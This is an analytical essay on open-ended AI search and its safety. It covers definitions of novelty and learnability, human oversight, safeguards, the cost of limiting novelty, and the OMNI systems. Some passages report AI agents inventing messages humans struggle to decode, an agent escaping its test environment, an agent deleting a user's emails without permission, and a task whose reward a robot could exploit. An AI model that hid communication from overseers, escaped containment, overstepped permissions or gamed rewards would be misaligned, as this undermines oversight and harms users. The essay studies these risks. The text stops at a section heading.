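Hughes and colleagues doubted that training larger models on more human data would produce the ability to make discoveries. They expected good data to run short, but their main reason was that discovery depends on what one has already found. A scientist forms a hypothesis, tests it, and uses the result to choose the next experiment. A dataset that taught this skill would have to record how ideas and inventions developed, and people seldom write that down in full. They granted that any superhuman AI will have learned from some particular body of data, but doubted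 that anybody could collect it efficiently in advance. The model would therefore have to generate much of its own data by acting and checking the results against some source of evidence. They sketched four overlapping ways to do this: reinforcement learning, models that criticise and revise their own work, automatic generation of new tasks, and evolutionary search in which a language model proposes the variations.

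If invention counts as one of the tasks, a superhuman AI must, almost by definition, be able to invent. But that doesn't mean it must keep inventing forever. Hughes and colleagues themselves point out that an AI-generating algorithm built to pass a Turing test, in which a machine has to seem human in conversation, could stop once it had passed.

### The definition

Sigaud, Baldassarre and colleagues (2023), in *A Definition of Open-Ended Learning Problems for Goal-Conditioned Agents*, called a process open-ended for an observer if, at any point, it will still produce something the observer considers new. Television static could pass that test if the observer counted every pattern of dots as new. Hughes and colleagues therefore added a second condition, learnability, and expressed both in terms of prediction.

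Suppose an observer has seen the first *t* artifacts and tries to predict artifact *T*. Let ℓ(*t*, *T*) be the error of that prediction, and let 𝔼 stand for its average over chance. The system is novel for this observer if

$$\forall t,\ \forall T>t,\ \exists T'>T:\quad \mathbb{E}[\ell(t,T')] > \mathbb{E}[\ell(t,T)]$$

In words, if the observer stops learning at any moment, then for every future artifact there is a later one that is even harder to predict. The system is learnable if

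$$\forall T,\ \forall t<T,\ \forall t' \text{ with } t<t'<T:\quad \mathbb{E}[\ell(t',T)] < \mathbb{E}[\ell(t,T)]$$

A system is open-ended for an observer if it is novel and learnable. Learnable means that seeing more of the history always makes a given artifact easier to predict.

Hughes and colleagues illustrate this with a system that designs aircraft. The errors below are invented, and belong to a student of aerospace engineering who tries to predict the next designs:

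| Designs seen so far | Error on design 4 | Error on design 5 | Error on design 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 7 | 9 |
| 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 |
| 3 | 3 | 5 | 7 |

The errors rise along each row, which makes the designs novel, and fall down each column, which makes them learnable. If both patterns continue, the system is open-ended for the student. The same system would not be open-ended for a mouse, which would also find the designs unpredictable but could not grasp the principles of flight, so its errors would never fall. It would not be open-ended for a superintelligent alien who already knew everything about aircraft either, because the alien could analyse every design but would find none of them new.

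Television static fails the test because the observer soon learns that every pattern is equally likely and then has nothing left to discover. Under the formula, it fails from the first picture, since an observer who has stopped learning is, on average, equally wrong about all later ones. If someone keeps switching to channels with new, arbitrary patterns, each channel may surprise the observer, but the old channels don't help predict the next one, so the system is novel but not learnable.

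Few real systems could satisfy the formulas forever, so Hughes and colleagues allow for systems that are open-ended up to some time limit. Their example is AdA, an agent that learned from a pool of 25 billion possible tasks in a simulated world. It kept gaining surprising new skills for about a month of training before the novelty began to level off.

*ROTATE* (2025), which trains agents to cooperate with unfamiliar partners, argues in an appendix that its method meets the 2024 paper's definition of open-endedness. Zhu and Van Roy (2026), in *An Information-Theoretic Definition for Open-Ended Learning*, object that novelty and learnability don't show whether an agent is improving at anything. They would measure how much information about its surroundings an agent needs to reach a given level of reward, and call the surroundings open-ended if some agent can keep raising that amount at a steady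 rate. A row of ten slot machines doesn't qualify, however long an agent plays, because identifying the best machine takes very little information. Their measure addresses the gap they identify, but it tracks reward, so it doesn't measure safety any more than the earlier definition does.

### The safety argument

People can oversee and direct a system only if they understand, at least in part, what it has made and why it matters. This gets harder as the artifacts become more complex. If the complexity keeps growing, people eventually can't understand the artifacts well enough to give informed direction, so the system is unsafe. They also can't learn from the artifacts, so by the paper's definition the system is no longer open-ended for them.

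Hughes and colleagues conclude that safety is a minimum requirement for any open-ended system worth building. If they are right, developers have a selfish reason to keep people informed, because a system that people can no longer understand also stops being useful to them.

Expert players of the board game Go have improved by studying AlphaGo's moves. But Hughes and colleagues suggest that an average player eventually stops learning from AlphaZero, a later program that taught itself, because its style becomes too strange to imitate. The "human observers" may therefore be a few specialists, on whom everyone else would have to rely.

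The argument also weakens the claim in the paper's title, that open-endedness is essential for superhuman AI. An AI whose discoveries nobody could follow might still be superhuman, but it would not be open-ended for people. Superhuman ability may require endless invention, but it does not require that people can learn from the inventions. Hughes and colleagues want people to be able to learn from such an AI, and someone would have to build in that property.

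### Prediction, understanding and harm

Learnability concerns prediction, and people can predict things without understanding them. Sailors used tide tables long before anybody could explain the tides. An observer also chooses which features to predict, and could get better at guessing the length and subject of a system's reports while missing what makes one of them dangerous. People can also understand things they couldn't have predicted, as a reader may when she follows every line of an unexpected proof. Oversight depends mostly on understanding, because people usually judge an artifact after it exists.

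Mathematics provided a test in late 2026. In October, OpenAI released 722 machine-written manuscripts with full or partial solutions to 372 open problems. In *The Industrialization of Noise*, DeMillo and Lipton (2026) complained that this separated "solving" from "understanding" and that mathematicians lacked the attention to absorb it all. In November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, used the company's Claude model to prove the Riemann hypothesis, the most famous open problem in mathematics. In *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, Landymore (2026) reports that the proof consists of millions of lines in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step. Two organisations confirmed it within a day. Alpöge published no readable account and estimated that a written version would be 60,000 pages long.

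People therefore know that the theorem is true, but for now they can learn almost nothing from the proof. Benjamin Friedman, a postdoctoral researcher, argues that believing such a result is basically an appeal to authority (*Human skepticism and formal verification*, Proofs and Prompts, 2026). In *The Mathocalypse* (2026), the computer scientist Scott Aaronson expects that mathematicians who understood the ideas in OpenAI's papers could do many new things with them. He sees this as a practical reason to keep human understanding central, unless people are happy to leave the understanding to AI as well.

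This example supports Hughes and colleagues' argument about usefulness more than their argument about safety. An unreadable proof teaches people little, but nobody has suggested that this one is dangerous. A computer could check it because mathematicians can state exactly what a proof has to achieve. Nobody can define harmlessness that exactly for a new drug or AI agent, so for most artifacts a mechanical check cannot replace understanding. The proof may also become readable, since Alpöge guessed that most of it was unnecessary.

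A more basic gap is that neither formula mentions harm. A system that designed ever deadlier poisons, each building on the last, could be both novel and learnable for a chemist. It would be more dangerous for being learnable, because people could put its lessons to use. Sheth, Wehner and colleagues (2026), in the conference version of *Safety Must Precede the Deployment of Open-Ended AI Agents*, adopt the definition but find that they have to add a separate term for harm. If *h* is the harm that a future artifact *A* would do, and *M* is what the observer has learned by time *t*, the estimated risk is

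$$R_t(A) = \mathbb{E}[h(A) \mid M_t]$$

They would accept an artifact only if this risk stays below some threshold. Their formula also supports part of the original argument, because the estimate depends on what the observer has learned, so people who have stopped learning from a system can no longer estimate its risks well. A system people can learn from isn't necessarily safe, but they are much less likely to be able to tell whether a system is safe if they can't learn from it.

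The formula would also work poorly as a warning signal. Read strictly, it requires every additional artifact to improve the prediction of every later one, so a single useless artifact breaks the condition, and so does ordinary forgetting. Hughes and colleagues describe somebody who reads through Wikipedia, forgets what a derivative is, and then struggles with an article on a more advanced rule of calculus. They suggest a weaker version that allows more history to make a prediction worse, as long as the probability of this stays below some small number δ. They do not say how small δ should be, or how far people may fall behind before somebody should stop the system.

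### When the observer is another AI

The definition allows any observer, including an AI. *TerraLingua* (2026) uses a language model as an observer to read the logs of a simulated society of AI agents and pick out new and interesting developments. Hughes and colleagues recognise that a superhuman AI with a better memory than ours might find its own work open-ended long after people could no longer follow it. They respond that human observers must come first for safety. This rule is sensible but doesn't follow from the formulas, which apply equally to all observers.

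AI agents can already communicate in ways that people find hard to follow. *GlossoGen* (2026) describes language-model agents that developed their own ways of writing to one another, which went well beyond abbreviations and helped them succeed at a task. According to the paper, most people would need considerable time and context to decode the messages.

A system of such agents could keep inventing and learning from its own inventions while people understood less and less. Under the definition, it would no longer be open-ended for people, even though the system itself had not changed. The safety argument therefore gives people a reason not to build or run such a system, but provides no mechanism for stopping one.

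### Five places for safeguards

Hughes and colleagues treat people and AI systems as parts of one process in which both create knowledge and pass it on, and look for safeguards at five points. They adapted this way of organising the risks from a 2020 survey by Andrew Critch and David Krueger, and also took most of the safeguards from earlier work.

The first risks in the paper come from what the AI creates and does. A discovery may have both peaceful and harmful uses, and the danger grows if the system can act on it at once. An agent may also exploit a badly written score or pursue the wrong goal. The paper proposes remedies from reinforcement learning. Safe exploration tries to avoid disastrous actions during learning, and impact regularisation penalises an agent for side effects.

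To help people understand what the AI has made, "Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence" proposes interpretability research, which looks inside a system to explain its behaviour. Doing this by hand for every field an open-ended system might enter would take enormous effort, so the paper suggests that AI might automate it. That AI would then need to be able to explain anything. The paper also favours designs that teach their users, such as debate, an existing proposal in which AI systems argue opposing sides in front of a human judge.

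Methods for guiding an open-ended system are harder to borrow from earlier work. Researchers have designed objectives that make an agent willing to accept correction, but an open-ended system often has no clear objective to modify, and it is unpredictable by design. Hughes and colleagues suggest keeping people in the loop and learning from their feedback. They add that a good system would have to show users unexpected and important artifacts, since users cannot ask about something they don't know exists. They say that directing such a system effectively while keeping it open-ended is an open problem.

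Hughes and colleagues also want society to adapt by thinking ahead about how new artifacts could affect markets, communities and states, and by guarding against runaway feedback such as flash crashes, in which prices collapse within minutes. They want decision-makers to change the rules quickly, and after the fact where necessary. They cite David Collingridge, who argued in 1980 that people at first know too little about a technology to regulate it well, and by the time they know enough, it is too entrenched to change easily. Open-ended AI would make this dilemma worse, because the next artifact may arrive before anybody has finished studying the last. Hughes and colleagues do not say who should act, on what evidence, or with what powers. Sheth and colleagues are slightly more specific, and call on policymakers to require audits of sufficiently capable systems.

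Finally, safe parts may combine into an unsafe whole. Two systems that are each open-ended alone might both stop being open-ended when they interact, which could leave society unable to respond to new problems. Hughes and colleagues know of no solution to such emergent risks and instead propose a general attitude towards failure.

### Safety that learns from failure

Hughes and colleagues argue, in a single paragraph, that if nobody can foresee the problems, the joint system of people and AI should be able to solve them as they arise. They want the system's safety to be anti-fragile, a term Nassim Nicholas Taleb coined for things that get stronger under stress. This would require better ways to understand and monitor emerging risks and to coordinate a quick response.

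Jin and Lee (2025), in *Position: AI Safety Must Embrace an Antifragile Perspective*, make a fuller case. In their terms, a robust system withstands a shock, a resilient one recovers from it, and an anti-fragile one improves because of it. To measure improvement, they compare the best possible plan, π\*, with the plan that looks best given what people believe at time *t*, π†:

$$\Delta(t) = V(\pi^*) - V(\pi_t^\dagger)$$

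Here *V* is how well a plan would turn out in the real world. Safety is anti-fragile if the average gap shrinks over time as people correct their beliefs, and fragile if it grows. Jin and Lee recommend repeated stress tests, outside testers, and a shared public register of AI vulnerabilities like the one for software. They admit that publishing a weakness may help attackers before anyone has fixed it.

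The 2024 paper also claims that catastrophic surprises are inevitable in complex systems. It supports this with a theorem that, in any setting with at least three states and two steps, some mistaken picture of the world will make a disastrous plan look best. The theorem shows that such mistakes are possible, but not that people are bound to make one.

Learning from failure works well when people can recover from the failure. Sheth and colleagues describe an AI agent that began deleting its user's emails after it lost an earlier instruction to ask first. That was bad for the user, but developers everywhere could learn from it. No one could learn from a disaster that left no survivors. Jin and Lee accept this limit and want the deliberate failures to take place in simulations or small trials from which people can recover. Hughes and colleagues state no such limit.

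Taleb himself draws the line sharply. Taleb, Read and colleagues (2014), in *The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)*, separate ordinary harm from ruin, meaning a loss from which there is no recovery. They warn that where ruin is possible, evidence arrives too late to be of use, and they put the burden of proof on whoever wants to take the risk. If every trial carries the same independent chance *p* of ruin, the chance of ruin within *n* trials is

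$$1-(1-p)^n$$

If *p* is one in 10,000, this comes to about 63 per cent after 10,000 trials and more than 99 per cent after 50,000. Open-ended searches can easily run that long. FunSearch, for example, needed about a million harmless iterations to find one useful rule for packing objects into containers.

Learning could change the calculation by lowering *p*. If developers learned enough from each trial to halve the danger of the next, the total chance of ruin could never exceed twice the initial *p*. But this would work only if the small failures revealed the causes of the fatal ones. Developers may learn from deleted emails how agents lose their instructions, although they would learn little about an agent that behaves well until it can no longer be stopped. Anti-fragile safety therefore suits the testing of systems that cannot yet do irreversible harm, while systems that can do such harm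 need safeguards that work the first time.

### Compared with the paper of 2020

Ecoffet and colleagues concentrated in 2020 on searches that produce agents and on the designer who sets the incentives. In 2024, Hughes and colleagues also considered language models, their users and the institutions around them. They made understanding a condition for calling a system open-ended, whereas the 2020 paper had treated it as one research direction among several.

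The two papers disagree about how compatible safety and creativity are. Ecoffet and colleagues saw a tension that might have no solution, whereas Hughes and colleagues stress that a safe system and a useful one need many of the same things. Sheth and colleagues later returned to the more pessimistic view, claiming that nobody can maximise safety, speed and novelty at once. Hughes and colleagues also treat agents that depart from their intended goals only as a risk, and drop the earlier suggestion that this might sometimes be desirable.

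Sheth and colleagues write that both papers only "briefly raised" safety concerns. That description fits the 2024 paper by Hughes and colleagues, which gives safety one short section, but not the 2020 paper by Ecoffet and colleagues, which is almost entirely about safety. Ecoffet and colleagues also proposed experiments and benchmarks that a small laboratory could have started on immediately. Hughes and colleagues propose no safety benchmark, but they suggest three ways to measure novelty and learnability: asking people, asking a language model, or training a program to predict the artifacts as they appear. Only asking people would show directly whether people can still learn from the artifacts.

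## Does restricting novelty defeat the purpose?

Constraining an open-ended system too tightly may limit the creativity that makes it valuable, according to *What If AI Never Stops Learning?*, ELLIS Institute Tübingen's summary of the work by Sheth and colleagues.

1. Valuable discoveries depend on stepping stones that nobody can recognise in advance.
2. A restriction removes some possible artifacts, and nobody knows which of them would have been stepping stones.

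Restricting novelty prevents a discovery only if the search has no other way to reach it. Even then, the restrictions defeat the purpose only if the loss is very large.

### Why the direct route fails

The maze experiments support the first premise. In the harder maze, novelty search nearly always reached the goal, while goal-directed search, which rewards closeness to the goal, succeeded in only 3 of 40 runs. Choosing parents at random succeeded in 4 of 40, so rewarding closeness worked no better than random selection. In an easier maze, novelty search and goal-directed search both succeeded every time, but novelty search needed about 18,000 trials on average and goal-directed search about 56,000.

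POET's obstacle courses are a harder test. Wang and colleagues used the same optimiser to train new walkers directly on courses that POET had invented and solved. They made five attempts at each course, each of up to 16,000 training steps. A walker needs a score of 230 to solve a course, but the best scores were 17.9 on courses with wide gaps, 39.6 on rough ground and 13.6 on tall stumps. Walkers lost 100 points for falling, so they learned to go as far as the first serious obstacle and stand still.

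Wang and colleagues tested whether agents could solve POET's courses if they practiced on easier ones first. Their curriculum began on flat ground and gradually enlarged the obstacles until they matched the target course, using as much computation as POET had used to solve it. This often worked on the easiest group of courses but failed on the two harder groups. *Enhanced POET* reports similar failures for both the curriculum and direct training on the target course, including with a different training algorithm.

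When Wang and colleagues stopped POET from transferring walkers between courses, it did not solve a single course in the hardest group. Dharna, Hoover and colleagues (2022), in *Transfer Dynamics in Emergent Evolutionary Curricula*, also conclude that high performance depends on transfer. Few engineers would have planned one of these transfers, which used obstacles to improve walking on flat ground. A walker on flat ground had learned to shuffle along in a crouch, and 3,000 more rounds of practice there did not change its gait. POET had put a copy of it on a course with small stumps, where it kept stumbling until it learned to stand up and jump. POET then moved the upright walker back to the flat course, where it eventually scored 349, against 309 for the crouching one.

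The comparison between POET and direct training favors POET, because POET had already solved every course in it. Wang and colleagues say that a method with no target fixed in advance often has to be analyzed after the fact, and that POET cannot guarantee reaching any particular target. Their results show that direct training cannot reach some skills, but not that open-ended search is better at any given task.

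### Experiments that took steps away

The closest tests of the second premise come from Avida, a digital world in which small programs copy themselves, mutate and compete for processing time. In *The evolutionary origin of complex features* (2003), Lenski, Ofria and colleagues gave programs extra processing time for performing any of nine logical operations. The hardest, called EQU, compares two strings of 32 binary digits and marks the positions where they agree. When the researchers rewarded all nine operations, 23 of 50 populations evolved EQU.

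Lenski and colleagues then stopped rewarding one or two of the eight simpler operations. They tried all 36 combinations, with ten populations for each. EQU still evolved at least once under every combination, and in 124 of the 360 populations overall (34 per cent, down from 46). The difference could be due to chance (p = 0.076). No single operation or pair was essential, but the programs did need some of the simpler operations. In the 23 original populations where EQU evolved, the parent of the first program to perform it could always perform at least four of them.

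Withdrawing the reward for an operation is milder than banning it, since a program can still perform the operation unrewarded. In *Experiments on the role of deleterious mutations as stepping stones*, Covert, Lenski and colleagues (2013) banned mutations that made a program less fit. The restricted populations ended up less fit than the unrestricted ones, because some harmful mutations had led the unrestricted populations to improvements they could not otherwise reach.

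The 2003 study had already traced one such case. A mutation removed one of a program's simple operations and cut its fitness by more than half, and only two programs ever had that genetic makeup. The next mutation in the line produced EQU. When the researchers reversed the harmful mutation, EQU disappeared. Covert writes on his blog that no one can predict which harmful mutation will turn out to help.

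This is good evidence for both premises, but "harmful" here means leaving fewer offspring, not endangering people. The ban blocked every step that lowered fitness, and a search needs such steps to get out of a dead end, as the robots in the maze did by moving away from the goal. A ban on dangerous artifacts would block a different set of steps, and none of these experiments measures how often dangerous artifacts are also useful stepping stones.

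### Limits that help

Novelty search itself depends on limits. When the experimenters removed two outer walls from the hard maze, robots could drive into the empty space outside, and novelty search reached the goal in only 5 of 100 runs. A robot could always finish somewhere new by driving a little further out, without learning anything about mazes. Goal-directed search did no better, reaching the goal in 2 of 100 runs.

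Two other limits did little to stop the search from finding the goal. The experimenters capped the archive at 250 behaviours, with new entries replacing the oldest, and all 40 runs succeeded. They also divided the maze into 16 squares and treated robots that finished in the same square as identical. The search then took about three times as long but still usually succeeded. It did much worse when they treated robots as identical if they finished equally far from the goal, succeeding in only 11 of 40 runs. This rule separated robots into far more distinct behaviours than the 16 squares did, but it grouped robots from different parts of the maze and so hid the stepping stones.

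Some methods exclude candidates that fail a basic test. Minimal criteria novelty search gives these candidates no credit for being new, and in two maze experiments it found solutions more consistently than plain novelty search. *Minimal Criterion Coevolution* (Brant and Stanley, 2017) evolved mazes together with agents that solve them, using a minimum standard in place of an objective. A single run produced a broad range of mazes and successful paths through them.

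A standard can also be too strict. Wang and colleagues point out that Brant and Stanley's method keeps a new problem only if some agent can already solve it. The method deletes slightly harder problems that an agent could have mastered with practice. POET would probably keep them, because it only requires that a new course look neither too easy nor too hard to learn from.

The designers chose these limits to help the search, and there is no reason to expect the same benefit from limits chosen to prevent harm. Still, novelty search did far better with the outside of the maze closed off, so a limit that removes possibilities does not necessarily lead to fewer discoveries.

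### An invented example

Simple arithmetic shows what the cost of a ban depends on. Suppose that a search can reach a valuable design by three separate routes, each with *n* intermediate designs, and that a safety rule bans each intermediate design independently with probability *p*. A route stays open with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The target is reachable if at least one route stays open, which has probability

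$$1-\left(1-(1-p)^n\right)^3$$

| Steps per route | Target reachable under a 10% ban | Target reachable under a 50% ban |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 99.3% | 57.8% |
| 10 | 72.4% | 0.3% |

A light ban on short routes has almost no effect, while a heavy ban on long routes makes the target practically unreachable. This is a problem for open-ended search, where routes are often long. In the population that Lenski and colleagues studied most closely, EQU appeared at the 111th step from the ancestor. A 10 per cent ban would leave a given route of that length open in about one in 120,000 cases.

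Having more routes makes the target more likely to stay reachable, up to a point. With ten ten-step routes instead of three, the target would stay reachable under a 10 per cent ban 98.6 per cent of the time. Under a 50 per cent ban, an even chance would require about 710 such routes. The Avida results suggest that there can be many alternative routes, at least to a target like EQU.

The least realistic assumption is that the bans are independent. Real rules ban kinds of things, such as robots that hit walls, and things of one kind tend to lie close together. Suppose instead that each of the three routes independently has a 10 per cent chance of being banned entirely and is otherwise left open. Each design is as likely to be banned as before, but the target now stays reachable 99.9 per cent of the time, however long the routes are. If all three routes ran through the same region and were banned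 together or not at all, the figure would be 90 per cent, still much better than the 72.4 per cent under independent bans. A designer who can describe a danger precisely is therefore less likely to cut off the target than one who bans scattered designs on suspicion.

Precision doesn't help when every route passes through the dangerous region. Somebody who wants a vaccine, for instance, may have to study the virus.

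### What the definition allows

Someone might object that a restricted search is no longer open-ended at all, because the definition by Hughes and colleagues requires artifacts to go on surprising the observer forever. But the errors only have to keep rising, and they can do that without ever passing a ceiling. Suppose that an observer who has seen the first *t* artifacts has an expected error on artifact *T* of

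$$c-\frac{1}{T-t+1}$$

where *c* is a constant. For a fixed *t*, the error rises with *T*, so the system is novel. For a fixed *T*, it falls as *t* grows, so the system is learnable. Yet the error never exceeds *c*. If *c* is 1, the error is 0.5 on the next artifact, 0.9 on the ninth from now and 0.99 on the ninety-ninth.

Even a system with only two possible artifacts can satisfy both conditions forever. One example is a lamp that is either on or off and has a 10 per cent chance of switching each second. An observer who looks away and guesses that nothing has changed will be wrong 10 per cent of the time after one second, 18 per cent after two and 24.4 per cent after three. The error rate keeps rising towards 50 per cent, and a more recent look always gives a better guess.

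Nobody would call the lamp creative, so the formulas leave out much of what people want from open-ended search. They can't show whether a particular limit on novelty would defeat its purpose.

### Where to put the limit

The stepping-stone argument applies to limits on what a search may try. Designers can also put limits elsewhere, and some of those remove few or no stepping stones.

| Limit on | Example | Cost in novelty |
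|---|---|---|
| What the search generates | POET builds courses from a few kinds of obstacle, each with a maximum size | Everything outside the format, and whatever it would have led to |
| What it tests | The program never runs a robot likely to hit a wall | The banned designs, and harmless ones rejected by mistake |
| What it keeps | The program deletes dangerous designs after testing them | The descendants of those designs |
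| What people release | A laboratory keeps a design to itself | Little, apart from ideas and feedback from outside |
| What the system may act upon | The system runs in a sealed test environment | Discoveries that need experiments in the real world |
| The pace of change | Each artifact may differ only slightly from the last | Mostly time, if small steps can lead to the same place |

Limits on testing, which Ecoffet and colleagues discuss under the name "selective discovery", lead designers to reject some harmless artifacts because they have to judge each artifact without trying it. More cautious designers will reject more of these harmless artifacts.

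Deleting an artifact after a test hinders the search a little less, because the result can still guide it. In novelty search, the archive only has to record where a robot finished, and that robot need not have offspring. A designer could treat dangerous artifacts the same way, recording them but never building on them. Finding them again would then earn no reward.

Limits on release and action still let a search use a dangerous artifact as a stepping stone. Sheth and colleagues suggest restricting what open-ended systems can do in the real world while oversight methods mature. This barely hinders a search for mathematical proofs, because a computer can check a proof inside a sealed environment, but a search for new drugs eventually needs a laboratory.

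But the limits that reduce novelty least also leave dangerous artifacts in existence, and someone could steal them or they could escape on their own. An OpenAI agent escaped from its test environment in 2026, which shows that escape is a real risk.

### Slowing the search down

Sheth and colleagues also propose keeping a search within a short distance of behaviour already known to be safe. They don't say whether the set of safe behaviours may grow. If it stays fixed, the search can never go beyond that short distance. If people check each new behaviour and then add it to the set, the search can eventually move far from where it started, and the rule mainly affects its speed.

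Another of their proposals is a complexity budget, which caps how much or how fast successive artifacts may change, so that human overseers can keep up. It is hard to decide which changes to measure. In 19 of the 23 Avida populations that evolved EQU, the first program that could perform it differed by a single mutation from a parent that could not. A budget for changes to the code would have allowed that mutation, even though it gave the program the most complex ability in the experiment. A strict budget for changes in ability might have blocked the mutation and kept EQU from evolving.

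Small changes also add up. The most common program at the end of the closely studied Avida run was 344 steps from its ancestor. If a budget allowed each program to be 1 per cent longer than its parent, the last program after that many steps could be about 30 times as long as the first. The budget gives people time to inspect each step, but it does not limit where the search ends up.

### When safety checks expire

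Sheth and colleagues argue that a safety check has a limited life, because artifacts that pass today may not be representative of later ones. They write the failure as a formula. If *Rₜ* is the risk that an observer estimates at time *t*, and ε is the highest acceptable risk, certification fails when

$$\exists\, t<t'<t^*:\quad R_t(A_{t'})\le\epsilon \ \text{ and } \ R_t(A_{t^*})>\epsilon$$

One future artifact looks acceptable, and a later one does not. But both estimates rest on what the observer knows at time *t*, so the formula describes somebody who already sees the later danger coming. The more worrying observer approves an artifact in advance and discovers the danger only when it arrives:

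$$R_t(A_T)\le\epsilon \ \text{ and } \ R_T(A_T)>\epsilon$$

This version fits their argument better. In a novel system, today's predictions are less reliable for some distant future artifacts than for the next one, so an old approval deserves less trust. The formula can't be used to determine when an approval expires, because an observer could be wrong about an artifact's details but still right about its danger. The obvious remedy is to repeat the checks as the system changes, which takes time but removes only the artifacts that fail.

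### Is the "impossible triangle" real?

Sheth and colleagues make a more sweeping claim, which they call the impossible triangle. They say that improving any two of speed, novelty and safety necessarily makes the third worse, and that this trade-off is "structural rather than accidental". Speed is the rate at which a system produces new artifacts, novelty is how original those artifacts are, and safety is how well the system respects its constraints and avoids harm.

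Sheth and colleagues support this claim with the example of the AI agent OpenClaw rather than deriving it from their definitions. OpenClaw reportedly passed 300,000 users within 60 days of its launch, while its public registry of add-on skills grew to more than 5,400. A security audit found 512 vulnerabilities in the registry. But Sheth and colleagues don't measure the skills' originality or compare OpenClaw with a slower-growing or less inventive project, so the case can't show that its poor security was unavoidable.

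The claim is also too strong. A badly designed system can improve on all three counts at once, for example if its programmers fix a fault that wastes trials on repetitive and dangerous artifacts. Trade-offs become unavoidable only when a system already makes the best use of its resources.

A weaker version of the claim is plausible. Suppose, for illustration, that reviewers have 100 hours a day and need one hour to check a familiar kind of artifact, so they can check 100 a day. If more original artifacts take four hours each, they can check only 25. A system that keeps producing 100 original artifacts a day will then leave 75 unchecked, unless it slows down or becomes less original. But more reviewers, or reliable automated ones, would ease the conflict, and Sheth and colleagues recommend research on automated oversight. The triangle is therefore a reasonable description of what happens when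 checking capacity is limited, but they assert the general law without showing it.

Their practical advice is for designers to choose a balance between control and creativity according to the stakes, and to state that choice openly. Art and games can tolerate a good deal of unchecked exploration, while drug discovery may need slower, more conservative searches.

### Replies to the critics

Some researchers expect open-ended systems to regulate themselves, because groups of agents sometimes learn to cooperate. Sheth and colleagues reply that cooperation in a controlled setting may not last through a long, loosely constrained run, and that groups can also amplify failures. Other researchers value open-ended search as a safety tool because it can reveal a model's weaknesses by generating varied attacks. Sheth and colleagues accept this but add that the same methods can cause failures that are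 harder to predict.

The critics closest to the stepping-stone argument think that limits on open-ended systems will either fail or destroy what makes them valuable. Sheth and colleagues answer that they want early analysis of the risks, not broad constraints on development. This largely avoids the objection, because analysis prevents no harm until somebody acts on it. It is also hard to reconcile with their position that the risks must be addressed "before further development". They could have replied that the limits likely to fail tend not to be the ones that destroy value. A sealed test environment may fail to hold but removes few stepping stones, while a narrow format like POET's is hard for a search to get round but removes a great many.

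The critics also treat every lost discovery as a drawback. In *Import AI 476*, Clark (2026) writes that creativity has seemed to him a key variable in how soon AI systems could improve themselves. He reports a benchmark of AI research on which the best model used computing power about 2.3 times as efficiently as human experts. If he is right about creativity, limits on novelty in AI research would also slow the runaway process that Clune warned about in 2019. People who fear that process would see some of the lost discoveries as a benefit.

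## Could people steer the search towards good discoveries and away from bad ones?

In 2020, Ecoffet and colleagues suggested training a model of human preferences and using it to guide an open-ended search. They also proposed a test of selective discovery, in which a search must find what people want without ever trying what they fear. Researchers have since made a good deal of progress on guiding searches, but almost always to make them more productive. The closest work on avoiding bad trials comes from robotics, where a bad trial can break the machine.

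### From human breeders to models of human taste

A person can guide an evolutionary search by choosing which artifacts breed, changing the rewards during a run, or stopping an agent that is about to do damage. Ecoffet and colleagues cited a 2014 experiment by Woolley and Stanley in which human choices made novelty search more efficient, and thought that such choices might also make its products safer. But guiding a large search this way takes a lot of human time. Spending five seconds on each of a million candidates would take one person 58 days of nonstop work.

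The proposed remedy came from reinforcement learning, where researchers had trained models on people's choices between pairs of behaviours. The models then supplied the many further judgements that people had no time to make.

*OMNI* (Zhang, Lehman and colleagues, 2023) uses an existing language model as a shortcut to a model of interestingness. The system applies two tests to choose which task a learning agent should practise next.

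One system chooses which tasks an agent practises by considering both its learning progress and whether people would find the tasks worth learning. To measure progress, the system regularly tests how often the agent succeeds at each task and keeps a fast-moving and a slow-moving average of the results. A wide gap between the averages means that the agent's ability is changing, so the agent practises that task more. This steers it away from tasks it has mastered and tasks it cannot learn, but an agent can also make endless progress at trivial things, such as arranging cutlery in slightly new ways. The system therefore gives a language model a list of what the agent can already do and prompts it to identify which other tasks people would find worth learning. It then multiplies the weight of every "boring" task by 0.001, which makes the agent very unlikely to practise it.

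Zhang and colleagues tried this in three simulated worlds. For the first, Crafter, a two-dimensional version of Minecraft, they picked 15 tasks as interesting, such as making a stone pickaxe. They added 90 dull variations, such as collecting a particular number of pieces of wood, and 1,023 tasks at which the agent always failed. The second, BabyAI, is a set of small rooms with 1,364 possible tasks, such as fetching a ball from behind a door. The third was a realistic kitchen with no fixed list of tasks. There, the language model GPT-4 invented tasks and wrote the code that checked whether the agent had succeeded. The table gives the median number of tasks learned over ten runs.

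| How the system chose tasks | Crafter, all tasks | Crafter, interesting tasks | BabyAI | Kitchen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 4 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| By learning progress | 55 | 9 | 4 | 2 |
| By learning progress and interest | 82 | 14 | 8 | 13 |

The Crafter test was easy for the judge because the researchers had made the boring tasks obviously repetitive. The judge also handled two other kinds of boring task, one of which reworded existing tasks. The kitchen result is harder to interpret because the random tasks there were mostly too difficult, so part of OMNI's advantage came from proposing easier ones.

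### Letting a language model write the world

In *OMNI-EPIC* (2024), Faldor, Cully and colleagues also removed the fixed world. A language model is given a few related tasks from the archive, including failed ones, and proposes a new task in words. It then turns the description into a program that contains the surroundings, the reward and a test of success. In a separate call, a language model compares the task with the most similar ones in the archive and rejects it if it adds nothing interesting. A simulated robot tries to learn the remaining tasks. If the robot fails at one, the system revises the program a limited number of times before recording the task as a failure.

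In one of five short runs, robots learned 16 tasks and failed at 6. In longer runs, the researchers saved computation by assuming every task could be learned. The system produced a significantly wider range of tasks in these runs than versions without the archive or without the judge of whether tasks were interesting. Fifty people checked the automatic test of success and agreed with it 72.7 per cent of the time.

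One program that the researchers published shows what can go wrong. The language model described a building site where a robot must sort debris into bins without hitting a moving bulldozer or excavator. In its code, a brick counts as picked up when the robot touches it, and as binned when it then touches the right bin. The robot loses one point for touching a vehicle and earns ten for binning a brick. The test of success does not count collisions, so a robot could drive into the bulldozer repeatedly and still pass.

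This task came from a run without training, so no robot trained on it. But it has the familiar gap between the ideal objective and the explicit incentives, and a language model wrote those incentives for more tasks than people are likely to read. Faldor and colleagues argue that the test of success is harder to exploit than the reward because agents do not learn from it. However, the test determines which tasks and agents later ones build on, so a mistake in it can still shape a long search.

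### Learning what people count as different

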